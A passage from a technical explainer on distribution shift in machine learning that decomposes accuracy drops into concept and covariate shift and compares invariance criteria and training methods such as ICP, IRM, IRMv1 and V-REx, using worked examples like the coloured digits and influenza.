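2. Select the inputs for which the estimated rise exceeds the tolerance.
3. On the rest of the data, test whether the average rise among these inputs really exceeds it.
4. If it does, repeat the test for various sets of variables, each time asking whether a change involving only these variables would leave an intolerable rise unexplained.

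In a simulation with ten inputs and 8,000 cases from each distribution, the relation between the inputs and the label changed only for extreme values of one input. SHIFT detected this change in 56% of runs, compared with 26% for a kernel test of conditional independence and 6% for an MMD test. A similar test covers covariate shift. When covariate shift harmed a subgroup, SHIFT detected it in 94% of runs and the MMD test in 46%.

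Step 4 needs some care because SHIFT flags a set of variables as a possible explanation when the test fails to reject it. With little data, the test rejects very few candidates, so almost all of them look like good explanations.

SHIFT's most convincing result involved a readmission model moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup with 42% of the patients. The number of emergency visits appeared to be the main source of both covariate and concept shift. The two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected it, the test no longer detected a subgroup significantly harmed by covariate shift.

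Singh and colleagues also studied insurance in Nebraska and Louisiana, and found that demographic variables, not income, could explain the harm. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Feng and colleagues treated age, sex and race as background variables, which excluded them from the ranking for concept shift. Singh and colleagues sorted all 34 variables into five groups and tested the groups. Both methods can identify only explanations that the analyst has included.

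### How common is concept shift?

The largest body of evidence comes from tabular data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE to census and traffic data from different places and years, using a tuned XGBoost model each time. They examined 169 pairs of training and test sets for which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of these pairs, concept shift accounted for over half of the drop. (Their introduction puts the share of pairs with mainly concept shift at 80%, without explaining the difference.) They also present seven examples in more detail:

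| Data | Training → test | Drop in points | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
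| Income | Mostly younger → mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift themselves, within California, because the natural ones contained so little covariate shift. They suspect that most of the concept shift comes from missing variables such as local economic conditions. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) expands the study to eight data sets and 172 pairs, and again finds that concept shift is the most common kind.

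In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) compared 19 kinds of model on 15 tasks. The drop in accuracy was correlated with the change in label frequencies (a correlation of 0.71) but not clearly with concept shift. They suggest that covariate shift may account for most of the remaining drop, though they call this finding exploratory.

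The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Label frequencies and P(Y|X) usually change together, as they do with influenza, so this correlation is compatible with a large role for concept shift. A correlation across 15 tasks also doesn't measure how much of each drop comes from concept shift, as a decomposition does, because the same amount of concept shift may have no effect on accuracy in one task and greatly reduce it in another.

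The two studies also cover different shifts. Several of the TableShift tasks separate training from test by a characteristic of the person, such as disability or body mass index, which creates covariate shift by design. In the three tasks that separate them by US region, accuracy fell by only 1.3 to 2.6 points. The 87.2% figure applies to pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, some as far apart as New York and Bogotá. It shows that concept shift is usually the main cause when a tabular model fails badly in a new place, but it doesn't measure how often concept shift occurs.

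For images, the evidence points towards covariate shift. The satellite classifier with ordinary training had a concept shift term of zero. Zhang and colleagues also attributed most of the accuracy lost between five hospitals in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, to changes in P(X). This is expected, since pathologists labelled these images by looking at them. Two data sets can't establish a general rule, and some newer work assumes covariate shift. One example is *TRACE* (2026), which explains how a model's error changes when a retrained version replaces it. It was tested partly on images, but because of this assumption, those results are not evidence that concept shift was absent.

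Models that predict students' answers clearly perform worse over time, but the data don't establish why. Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, trained models to predict whether students on an online platform would answer the next question correctly, then tested them on data from later school years. Over four years, AUROC fell by about 0.03 for a simple model with some 2,000 parameters and by about 0.17 for a neural network with 12.4 million.

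The decline in the models' performance has been interpreted as vulnerability to concept drift, but without a decomposition, we can't tell how much of it is concept shift. The share of correct answers on the platform also fell, from 72.8% in 2019–20 to 66.0% in 2023–24, and the student population changed. The network with the largest decline takes individual exercises as its input, so a different selection of exercises might have hurt it even if students learned as before.

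### When the inputs barely overlap

DISDE measures concept shift only on inputs shared by the training and test data, and these may be a small and unusual part of the data. In the experiment with nobody over 25 in the training data, the concept shift term of zero applies only to people up to 25. The 17.2 points in the third term come from older people. If the relationship between inputs and employment had also changed for them between training and test, the resulting loss would still have appeared in the third term.

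The third term compares errors under the test relation, whatever that relation is, so it is not a pure measure of covariate shift. A large value means only that the model does badly on unfamiliar inputs.

Real training and test data can overlap much less. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares supply-chain records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one group of tasks, three of the six features had no overlap between training and test. In another group, six of the seven had none, including the product and the customer. A single feature without overlap leaves the shared distribution empty. One could drop these features and decompose the loss over the rest, but the middle term would then include any change in the products and customers. Chen and Xia's neighbour comparison still works in such cases, but it does not decompose the loss.

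The average weight of the training cases before rescaling measures how much the training and test inputs overlap. It is 0.5 if they have the same distribution and 0 if they don't overlap. It is 0.42 for the two groups of patients and 0.43 for the coloured pictures, so the decompositions above cover most of the data. If the average were 0.02, the concept shift term would describe only a few percent of the cases, and a handful of those cases could determine its value.

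### Concept shift without a drop, and drops that no model could avoid

All these methods explain a change in one model's loss, but concept shift can leave that loss unchanged. The digit classifier classifies 75% of the coloured pictures correctly both in training and at test. With Z as the full picture, DISDE splits the total change of zero in its accuracy into 11.5, 1.6 and −13.1 points. The middle term is small even though P(Y|X) has changed greatly, because the effects on different pictures cancel. The classifier's error rate rises from 6% to 75% for red pictures of the digits 0–4, and falls from 65% to 4% for green ones. A search for harmed subgroups, as in SHIFT, would find the red pictures of these digits.

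The middle term can be negative. When the risk of a disease rises from 60% to 90%, as in the earlier example, the accuracy of a model that always answers "yes" also rises from 60% to 90%, so the concept shift appears as a gain of 30 percentage points.

If the risk falls from 90% to 60% instead, the model's accuracy drops by 30 points, and DISDE correctly attributes the drop to concept shift. But retraining on new data with the same features would not recover any of the loss, because the outcome has become harder to predict and "yes" is still the best prediction.

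To find out how much of the loss is avoidable, we have to compare the model with the best one for the test distribution. Liu and colleagues do this with relative regret:

relative regret = (model's test error) / (lowest possible test error) − 1

Models trained on the largest demographic group in each of five popular tabular benchmarks had small relative regret when tested on the smallest group, so the relation learned from one group was nearly the best available for the other.

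On the coloured digits, the best classifier for the test distribution has an error rate of 10%. The relative regret is 8 for the colour classifier, which misclassifies 90% of the pictures, and 1.5 for the digit classifier, whose accuracy did not drop.

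## Which property should a representation have to avoid concept shift?

A decomposition explains a drop in accuracy after it has happened. Preventing the drop means training a model on features Z with little latent concept shift, I(Y;T|Z), but nobody can compute that quantity during training because it involves test labels. Federici and colleagues compare four substitutes that need only the training data. Each one adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

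(training error) + λ × (penalty)

With a larger λ, the features satisfy the criterion more strictly, usually at the cost of some information about the label.

### What each criterion removes

- Information bottleneck, I(X;Z): Z should contain little information about the input. This removes whatever contributes least to predicting the training labels.
- Independence, I(E;Z): Z should have the same distribution in every environment. This removes anything that is more common in one environment than in another.
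- Sufficiency, I(Y;E|Z): P(Y|Z) should be the same in every environment. This removes features whose relation to the label varies.
- Separation, I(E;Z|Y): P(Z|Y) should be the same in every environment. This removes features that vary between environments among cases with the same label.

A representation must discard some information, because a model that keeps everything and fits the training data perfectly can't avoid the error caused by concept shift. But the information bottleneck ignores E, so it may discard the wrong information. If the input in the coloured-digits example is only the colour and the digit group (0–4 or 5–9), dropping either feature lowers I(X;Z) by 0.63 nats. Dropping the digit group loses 0.07 nats of information about the training label, compared with 0.21 for the colour. Compression therefore removes the digit group first, which raises the latent concept shift from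 0.219 to 0.283 nats. Once λ reaches 1, no feature is worth keeping, because Z can't contain more information about the label than about the input it comes from.

Independence fails on the same data for a different reason. Colour and digit each have the same distribution in both training environments, so I(E;Z) is zero whether Z encodes colour or digit. The penalty is the same for both, and training favours colour because it fits the training labels better.

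### Two guarantees

Sufficiency and separation both give upper bounds on latent concept shift. The bound that applies depends on how cases ended up in the training or test data.

Suppose first that this depends only on the environment, apart from pure chance. For example, a team trains a model on data from some hospitals and uses it in others. Then

I(Y;T|Z) ≤ I(Y;E|Z)

For the proof, note that E and T together are at least as informative about the label as T alone:

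I(Y;T|Z) ≤ I(Y;ET|Z) = I(Y;E|Z) + I(Y;T|Z,E)

The last term is zero. Once we know the hospital, T is either fixed or random, so it adds nothing about the patient's label.

This last step fails if selection also depends on the label, for example if a hospital mostly contributes cases that turned out to be cancer. Separation still gives a bound, though a weaker one:

I(Y;T|Z) ≤ I(Y;T) + I(E;Z|Y)

I(Y;T) is the label shift between training and test. The proof first adds I(Z;T), which is never negative, and then splits the total with the label first:

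I(Y;T|Z) ≤ I(YZ;T) = I(Y;T) + I(Z;T|Y)

The second term is bounded in the same way as before:

I(Z;T|Y) ≤ I(Z;ET|Y) = I(E;Z|Y) + I(Z;T|Y,E)

Again the last term is zero, because T is only chance once we know the label and the environment.

In the influenza model, fever satisfies separation exactly, so the second bound equals the label shift of 0.102 nats, while the actual concept shift is 0.043 nats. If we also know how common influenza is in the epidemic, reweighting by label frequencies removes this concept shift. A model that fitted the autumn data exactly is then exactly right in the epidemic too.

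### From the training data to the whole distribution

Both bounds concern the pooled training and test data, but the penalties use only the training environments. A guarantee carries over only if several conditions hold.

Both proofs assume that E includes everything that influenced the selection, except that the separation bound also allows the label to influence it. If E records the hospital, but doctors also chose patients by an unrecorded impression of how ill they were, neither proof applies.

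There must also be a representation that satisfies the criterion and still predicts the label. A constant representation, which has the same value for every input, always satisfies independence and separation but is useless for prediction. But *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that a constant representation satisfies sufficiency only if the label frequencies are the same in all environments.

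Finally, a criterion that holds across the training environments must hold across the whole distribution. This is a much stronger condition than it may seem. If each environment belongs entirely to training or entirely to test, and there is only one test environment, the chain rule gives

I(Y;E|Z) = I(Y;T|Z) + s_train × I_train(Y;E|Z)

Here s_train is the share of training data in the pool. For the colour feature, the left side is 0.29 nats. Of this, 0.283 is latent concept shift, and the rest is two thirds of the 0.00997 nats measured between the training environments. We can therefore measure only the part of the bound that is not latent concept shift. A small training value limits nothing by itself, and if the training environments are too alike, it can be zero for a feature that fails at test.

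### One identity links three of the criteria

As with the shift between training and test, we can split the information about the environment with the label first or the features first:

I(E;YZ) = I(E;Y) + I(E;Z|Y)
I(E;YZ) = I(E;Z) + I(E;Y|Z)

Setting these equal gives

I(E;Z|Y) + I(E;Y) = I(E;Y|Z) + I(E;Z)

In words, the separation penalty plus the difference in label frequencies equals the sufficiency penalty plus the independence penalty.

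If the label frequencies are the same in every environment, I(E;Y) is zero, and a representation satisfies separation exactly when it satisfies both sufficiency and independence. If the frequencies differ, sufficiency and independence can't both hold, because their penalties add up to at least I(E;Y). Another way to see this is that the label frequency in an environment is the average of P(Y|Z) over P(Z), so if both were the same everywhere, the label frequency would be too.

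Separation and sufficiency usually conflict as well. This result comes from fairness research, where E is a group such as sex or race. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) cites a theorem by Chouldechova that if the groups have different label frequencies, a binary classifier that makes any mistakes can't satisfy both.

### The case against matching feature distributions

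Independence is an intuitive goal, and there is a theorem in its favour. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound of the form

test error ≤ training error + (distance between the feature distributions) + (disagreement between the label relations)

If the representation Z has the same distribution in training and test, the middle term is zero. If P(Y|Z) also stays the same, a model that does well in training does well at test. But the method does not control the last term. In the paper's example, this term becomes large because the encoder gives training inputs the same representations as test inputs with the opposite label.

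When label frequencies differ between training and test, the damage is unavoidable. Zhao and Gordon give a short proof. If Z has the same distribution in both data sets, any classifier based on Z answers "yes" equally often in both, say for a share r of the cases. In each data set, its error rate is at least the gap between r and the true share of positive cases. The two error rates therefore add up to at least the difference between the two true shares:

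training error + test error ≥ |P_train(Y=1) − P_test(Y=1)|

Influenza affects 10% of patients in autumn and 50% in the epidemic, so with features that satisfy independence, the two error rates must sum to at least 40 percentage points. Predicting influenza for everyone with a fever is wrong for 10% of patients in each season, for a total of 20 points. The fever rule does better because it predicts influenza more often in the epidemic.

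The earlier bound by Zhao and colleagues also covers features that match only approximately:

training error + test error ≥ ½ (d(Y) − d(Z))²

Here d is the square root of the JS divergence between training and test, measured in bits, and the bound applies if d(Y) is at least d(Z). The proof again uses the triangle inequality. The predictions come from Z, so their distributions in training and at test can't be further apart than those of Z. In each data set, the distance between the true label frequencies and the predicted ones is at most the square root of the error rate. Going from the training labels to the test labels by way of the predictions gives

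d(Y) ≤ d(Z) + √(training error) + √(test error)

and squaring leads to the bound. For influenza with perfectly matched features, it requires only 7 points of error instead of 40, so it is a loose bound. Its use is in showing that the guaranteed error rises as the features become more alike.

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect by training a domain-adversarial network to transfer between three collections of digit images with different label frequencies. Test accuracy rose quickly for about ten iterations, then slowly declined while training accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, but long training can hurt test accuracy for other reasons. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that seek independence "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ, and proposes matching P(Z|Y) instead, which is separation.

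### Two altered versions of the coloured digits

Federici and colleagues built two variants of the coloured digits which show that separation is not always the better choice. The colours depend on the label and the environment as before, and the test environment is unchanged, so both classifiers have the same test accuracy as on the original data. Three quarters of the training data now come from the first environment.

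In the first variant, the environments differ in label frequency. Label 0 makes up 60% of the first training environment, 20% of the second and 50% of the test environment. The digit depends on the label in the same way in every environment, with a digit from 0 to 4 appearing in 75% of label 0 cases and 25% of label 1 cases.

In the second variant, the environments differ in digit frequency. The digits 0–4 make up 60%, 20% and 50% of the three environments, and the label depends on the digit as in the original.

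The table shows the penalties in the training data, in nats, along with the latent concept shift that they are supposed to prevent.

| Data | Feature | Independence | Sufficiency | Separation | Latent concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Colour | 0 | 0.00997 | 0.00997 | 0.283 |
| Original | Digit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label frequency differs | Colour | 0.0258 | 0.0444 | 0.00683 | 0.306 |
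| Label frequency differs | Digit | 0.0152 | 0.0481 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit frequency differs | Colour | 0.00636 | 0.0164 | 0.00760 | 0.306 |
| Digit frequency differs | Digit | 0.0633 | 0 | 0.0481 | 0 |

(Federici and colleagues print 0.000636 for the independence of colour in the second variant, but the identity above holds only with 0.00636.)

When label frequency differs between training environments, the sufficiency penalty is slightly lower for colour than for the digit, so it favours the wrong feature. Among pictures of the digits 0–4, 82% have label 0 in the first environment and 43% in the second, because label 0 is rarer in the second. The digit therefore looks unstable, although the way labels produce digits has not changed. The same happens to colour, with label 0 applying to 93% of red pictures in the first environment and 50% in the second.

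The identity explains why sufficiency favours colour over the digit. The sufficiency penalty equals I(E;Y), which is 0.0633 here, plus the separation penalty minus the independence penalty. Colour follows the label more closely in training, so it also reveals more about the environment, and the independence penalty subtracted from its total is larger. The full image has an even lower sufficiency penalty of 0.0371, so strengthening the penalty would not remove colour from the representation. If we could include the test environment, the sufficiency penalties would be 0.336 for colour and 0.032 for the digit, which would correctly favour the digit, but separation gives the correct order from the training data alone.

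When digit frequency differs, the roles reverse. The digits 0–4 have label 0 in 75% of cases in both training environments, so the digit satisfies sufficiency. But among pictures with label 0, the share of digits 0–4 is 82% in one environment and 43% in the other, while the share of red pictures only goes from 90% to 80%. Separation therefore penalizes the digit six times as heavily as the colour.

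Independence gives the correct ranking in the first variant and the wrong one in the second. Even the correct ranking is not evidence for using independence, since the digit has the lower penalty only because it predicts the label less well, and a constant would have a penalty of zero.

When Federici and colleagues optimized the criteria directly, the results agreed with the table. In the first variant, only separation removed the latent test error without discarding the whole image. In the second, sufficiency worked, while separation and independence did no better than blind compression.

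### What we need to know about the data

In both variants, the label and digit frequencies differ between the training environments, so choosing a criterion requires knowing how these differences arose. In the first variant, the environment changes how common the labels are, and the inputs are generated from the labels. In the second, the environment changes the inputs, and the labels are generated from them.

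Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, reach a similar conclusion for a related problem. They want predictions to stay the same if someone changes an irrelevant attribute of a case, such as the sentiment of a product review. This attribute replaces E in the penalties, although it is not a source of data and all cases may come from one environment. Such predictions satisfy separation if the label causes the text, and independence if the text causes the label and the attribute and label have a hidden common cause.

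Independence is the right choice, for example, when a model predicts whether readers will find a review helpful. Readers judge the text, so the text causes the label. Suppose that book reviews tend to be more positive and more often marked as helpful, which makes product type a common cause of sentiment and helpfulness. Separation would compare reviews with the same helpfulness label. Among helpful reviews, the negative ones may well be better written, because fewer of them are about books and they relied more on good writing to be marked as helpful. Separation would then penalize a representation for capturing writing quality, which the model should use.

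Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. When the label (whether the product was tagged as clothing) caused the text, the independence penalty made predictions more sensitive than using no penalty did. The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the link between sentiment and label changed at test time.

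The criteria are necessary but not sufficient, however. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that satisfying them does not limit how much the prediction for an individual case would change if the attribute changed.

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) prove in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no fixed independence condition can cover all these situations. Their experiments suggest that the choice of condition and how it is applied both affect accuracy. They used photographs of toys in which the lighting depended on the toy's category. Requiring independence from the lighting gave 72.7% test accuracy, and separation gave 79.7%. Applying separation within each environment gave 85.4%, because the environments contained different toys and pooling them mixed up differences in toys with differences in lighting. They tuned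 the models on data from the test distribution, so these accuracies are probably higher than a real deployment would achieve.

The table matches what we may know about the data to a criterion.

| How the data came about | Example | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Environments differ in their inputs, and the label follows from the inputs | Pictures that people label by looking at them | Sufficiency |
| Environments differ in label frequency, and the inputs follow from the label | Influenza and fever | Separation |
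| Cases entered the training data partly because of their label | Cholesterol data from patients with chest pain | Separation, with a correction for label frequencies |
| The label follows from the inputs, and shares a hidden cause with an irrelevant attribute | Helpfulness and sentiment of reviews | Independence from the attribute |

Kaur and colleagues show that we can use data to check whether an attribute is related to the label at all. But if the stable features also vary between environments, we can't tell from observed data whether the two are related because the label causes the attribute, because they share a common cause, or because of how the cases were selected.

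Behnam and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*. They start from the observation that an informative feature brings the right penalty to zero but not the wrong one, a pattern that also appears in the altered digits. Their method trains a representation for accuracy while giving the most weight to whichever of the three penalties is smallest. On synthetic data, it identified the right criterion in at least 89% of runs with 2,000 examples and 95% with 5,000. The theory assumes that the environment acts through hidden variables and never directly changes the relation between inputs and label, so it does not cover a new eligibility rule or a new definition of spam.

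Behnam and Wang also say that a sufficiency-based method did poorly on coloured digits because it used the wrong criterion. This is doubtful, because with equal label frequencies the digit satisfies all three criteria. On PACS, the collection of images in different styles, their method selected sufficiency when photographs or cartoons were held out for testing, and separation when paintings or sketches were. In all four cases, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that any of the three criteria held exactly.

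## Do training methods that seek invariance work?

Several training methods look for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. They do well on data with planted shortcuts whose relation to the label clearly differs between environments. In broader comparisons, they have rarely beaten carefully tuned ordinary training (ERM) by much.

ERM does not always need replacing. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyses a model with one stable feature and one shortcut, the same structure as the coloured digits. In this model, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights follows the shortcut once the shortcut matches the label more often in training than the stable feature does. In the digits, the colour matches the label in 85% of training pictures and the digit group in 75%, so ERM follows the colour.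 This reduces test accuracy only if the colour matches the label in fewer than 75% of test pictures. If the colour matches in more than 75%, avoiding it reduces accuracy.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a property of causes. The label's distribution given exactly its direct causes stays the same when other variables change, as long as nothing acts on the label itself. This need not hold for a set that leaves out a cause or includes an effect of the label. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), uses this in reverse:

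1. For a set of variables S, test whether the relation between S and the label is the same in every environment.
2. Repeat the test for every possible set, including the empty one.
3. Return the variables that belong to all of the accepted sets.

In the linear version, a set passes if the label equals a weighted sum of its variables plus noise, with the same weights and the same noise distribution in every environment.

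The last step gives ICP its guarantee. The set of direct causes is one of the sets tested, and a test at the 5% level wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. When that set is accepted, any variable common to all accepted sets must be a direct cause. So with at least 95% probability ICP returns no false causes, however many sets it tests, though it may return very few variables.

With unlimited data, the sufficiency penalties from the previous section determine which sets pass for the three versions of the coloured digits:

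| Data | Accepted sets | ICP returns |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Empty set, digit | Nothing |
| Digit frequency differs | Digit | Digit |
| Label frequency differs | None | No answer |

In the original version, label 0 is equally common in both environments, so the empty set passes, and its intersection with the set containing the digit is empty. In the last version, no set passes, which at least shows that ICP's assumption is wrong.

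Peters and colleagues give a real example from experiments that switch off yeast genes. One gene's activity varied more in these experiments than in ordinary cells, so the empty set of predictors failed the invariance test. The difference was no longer significant after conditioning on a second gene's activity.

With 20 variables, ICP has to test over a million subsets. It also needs variables that could plausibly be causes, unlike single pixels.

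### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant Risk Minimization* replaces the search over sets of variables with a search over representations. Let Φ be the encoder, w the classifier on top of it, and Rₑ the risk, which is the average loss in environment e. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is then a problem with two levels:

minimize Σ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, summed over the training environments

subject to: w is the best classifier for the features Φ in every training environment

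The inner level finds the best classifier for given features in each environment. The outer level searches for features that predict well and for which the same classifier is best in every environment. With binary labels, log loss and no restriction on the classifier, this requirement is the sufficiency criterion, because the best classifier outputs P(Y|Z). With squared loss, the requirement is weaker because only the average label for given features has to stay the same across environments, while the spread around it may change.

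The paper illustrates this with a small regression problem, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ also has variance σ², which is 10 in the first training environment and 20 in the second. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 in both environments, while the best coefficient for X₂ alone is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. ERM on the pooled data gives X₂ a weight of 0.94 and X₁ only 0.06, since X₂ is much closer to Y. ICP rejects X₁ because the noise in Y has a different variance in each environment, but IRM with squared loss accepts it.

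### From two levels to one penalty

For a neural network, solving the inner problem again after every change to the encoder would be very slow, so the paper turns the constraint into a penalty in four steps.

With the obvious penalty, the distance between w and the best classifier for each environment, training by small steps can't reach a solution in which the encoder removes X₂. If the encoder multiplies X₂ by a small number c, the best classifier compensates by multiplying its coefficient on X₂ by 1/c, so the distance grows without limit as c approaches zero. The distance falls to zero when c is exactly zero and X₂ is removed.

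The second step penalizes the gradient of the risk with respect to w. For a linear classifier with squared loss, this gradient is zero exactly when w is the best classifier, and this gradient changes smoothly with c.

The third step is to hold w fixed. Otherwise, the encoder could shrink all its features while w grew to match, which would reduce the gradient without changing any predictions.

Finally, w can be the number 1, so that the encoder's output is already the prediction. The paper proves that for linear predictors a single number is enough to check whether some representation with a shared best classifier exists. The result is the practical method, IRMv1:

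minimize Σ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (derivative of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The derivative shows whether multiplying all outputs by a constant would lower the loss in that environment. A classifier's outputs are log-odds, so multiplying them makes all its predictions more confident or less confident.

Take a colour classifier that gives its answers a probability of 85%, the correct figure for the pooled training data. It should be more confident in the first environment, where the correct figure is 90%, and less confident in the second, where it is 80%. The derivative in the first environment is

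log(0.85/0.15) × (0.85 − 0.9) = −0.087

and in the second it is +0.087. The two squares add up to 0.015. A digit classifier with a probability of 75% has no penalty, but its risks add up to 0.28 more. It therefore has the lower total once λ exceeds about 19. In the paper's experiment with a neural network, IRMv1 reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% at test, where ERM had managed only 17.1%.

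### Risk extrapolation

Risk extrapolation (V-REx), which Krueger and colleagues introduced in 2020, is simpler. It penalizes differences in the risk itself:

minimize Σ Rₑ + β × (variance of Rₑ across the training environments)

The reasoning is that if the risk does not change between the training environments, it may not change in more extreme ones either. The colour classifier above has risks of 0.336 and 0.509, with a variance of 0.0075. The digit classifier has a risk of 0.562 in both environments, so its variance is zero and V-REx also favours it if β is large enough.

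But a stable relation does not guarantee a stable risk. In the regression problem, predicting Y from X₁ gives a risk of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, a variance of 25. Predicting that Y equals X₂ gives a risk of 1 in both, a variance of zero. The shortcut, X₂, has both the lower risk and the lower penalty, so it scores better than X₁ under V-REx at every value of β. IRMv1 avoids this problem here because its penalty is zero for X₁ and positive for X₂. In practice, the problem could arise whenever one hospital measures an outcome less precisely than another.

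### When the stable feature is perfect

Sufficiency can also fail to remove a shortcut for the opposite reason, that there is no noise. Suppose that the digits 0–4 always have label 0 and the others always have label 1. A representation with both digit and colour then satisfies sufficiency, because the label doesn't depend on the environment once the digit is known. IRM therefore doesn't penalise keeping the colour, and neither does V-REx, since the risk can be zero in every environment.

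Ahuja and colleagues built the information-bottleneck variant of IRM in 2021 to fix this failure. Among the representations that satisfy the IRM constraint, it selects the one with the lowest entropy. In the noiseless digits, dropping the colour lowers the entropy of the features from 1.12 to 0.69 nats without losing information about the label. The bottleneck would not be safe without the IRM constraint, which stops it from removing the digit before the colour in the original data.

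A model can use the colour without making mistakes. Li proves that when a stable feature perfectly predicts the label, penalized logistic regression gives the shortcut some weight, but always less than the stable feature. Its answers therefore stay correct even if the shortcut reverses, although its probabilities get worse. This result depends on both features taking only two values of equal size. If the shortcut can take much larger values, even a small weight on it can change the answer.

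### Where IRMv1 departs from IRM

IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying the classifier's outputs by a constant would improve it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath et al., 2021) showed that this check is not enough to ensure invariance, even on problems as simple as the coloured digits.

To see how, suppose that the digit group matches the label in 90% of pictures, and that the colour matches it in 80% in one training environment and 75% in the other. Write label 0, the digits 0–4 and red as +1, and their opposites as −1. With squared loss, the IRMv1 penalty for a prediction f is zero if the average of f² equals the average of f × Y in every environment. The best predictor based on the digit, 0.8 × digit, satisfies this. So does

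f = 0.625 × digit + 0.331 × colour

This predictor satisfies the condition however often the colour matches the label, so adding environments would not raise its penalty. Its training risks are 0.30 and 0.33, compared with 0.36 for the digit predictor, so it has a lower IRMv1 objective for every λ. If the colour matches the label only 10% of the time at test, its risk rises to 0.76. ERM does better, with a risk of 0.61, and the digit predictor's risk stays at 0.36.

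The full two-level problem would reject this representation. The four kinds of picture give four different values of f, so an unrestricted classifier could recover the colour from f and would need different predictions in each environment. (In this example the damage is limited to the predicted values. The digit still outweighs the colour, so the sign of f gives the same yes-or-no answers as the digit predictor.)

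Federici and colleagues make the same point in terms of the criteria. A sufficient representation is optimal for IRM, but a representation can be optimal for IRM without being sufficient. In their experiments, IRM ended far from the best solution on both altered versions of the coloured digits. Sufficiency is the wrong criterion when label frequency differs, but it is the right one when digit frequency differs, so the failure in the second case must come from the algorithm.

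They found a possible cause in the penalty's gradient, which quickly became too small to change the encoder as λ increased. Larger batches of training examples made the gradient less noisy but no larger. A penalty close to zero can therefore mean either that training has succeeded or that it has stalled. Methods for the other criteria also have difficulties. An adversarial method for separation was unstable on the data where separation is the right criterion, and it needed 64 updates of its environment classifier for every update of the encoder.

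### What a stronger penalty does

A user might expect a larger λ to remove more of the shortcut. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, show that this depends on the form of the penalty. They borrow a method from the physics of phase transitions, which is to study an objective near the point where the model barely uses the shortcut. There, the lowest powers of the model's weights determine what happens. For a simple model with one feature, the strength with which the trained model uses it is

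max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ)

Here a is the strength of the feature's relation to the label in training, γ is its sensitivity to the environment, μ is the usual penalty on large weights, and m describes the curvature of the loss. λ₂ and λ₄ scale the invariance penalties that depend on the second and fourth powers of the model's weights, respectively.

With a = 0.7, μ = 0.1, m = 1 and γ = 0.01, the model uses the feature with strength 0.6 when there is no invariance penalty. The strength falls to exactly zero at λ₂ = 480. It is still 0.10 at λ₄ = 480, and 0.01 at λ₄ = 4,800.

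V-REx behaves mainly like the fourth-power penalty, so it shrinks a shortcut gradually but leaves some of it at any finite β. Penalties that match average features between environments are second-power penalties and can remove a shortcut completely. IRMv1 starts out like V-REx, but its higher-power terms have mixed signs, so the shortcut can shrink, grow again and then suddenly drop as λ increases.

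The formula is exact only for the simple model, but Wang and colleagues saw broadly the same patterns in small neural networks. Strong penalties also damaged the stable feature. This happened earlier with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, probably because chance differences between small samples make even a stable feature look unstable. λ must be large enough to suppress the shortcut but small enough to spare the stable feature, and there may be no such value.

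### Comparisons with ordinary training

The best-known comparison is DomainBed, a collection of image-classification tests that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in 2020. When they tuned ERM as carefully as the specialized methods, none of those methods clearly beat it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reviews two 2021 studies that reached similar conclusions. One found no consistent advantage for IRM on naturally occurring shifts. The other tested IRM on judging whether one sentence implies another. IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, but did better when they differed in a known bias.

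Grunenwald and colleagues then tested IRMv1 under favourable conditions. They planted three kinds of shortcut in three collections of text. In the first kind, the label determined which of several neutral words, such as "moon" or "sun", appeared throughout a book review. The word matched the label in 70% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never at test. The other two kinds came from a hidden common cause and from biased selection. A fixed language model turned each text into features, and ERM and IRMv1 trained only a linear classifier on those features. The table shows test accuracy in percent, first for ERM and then for IRMv1.

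| Origin of the shortcut | Helpfulness of reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
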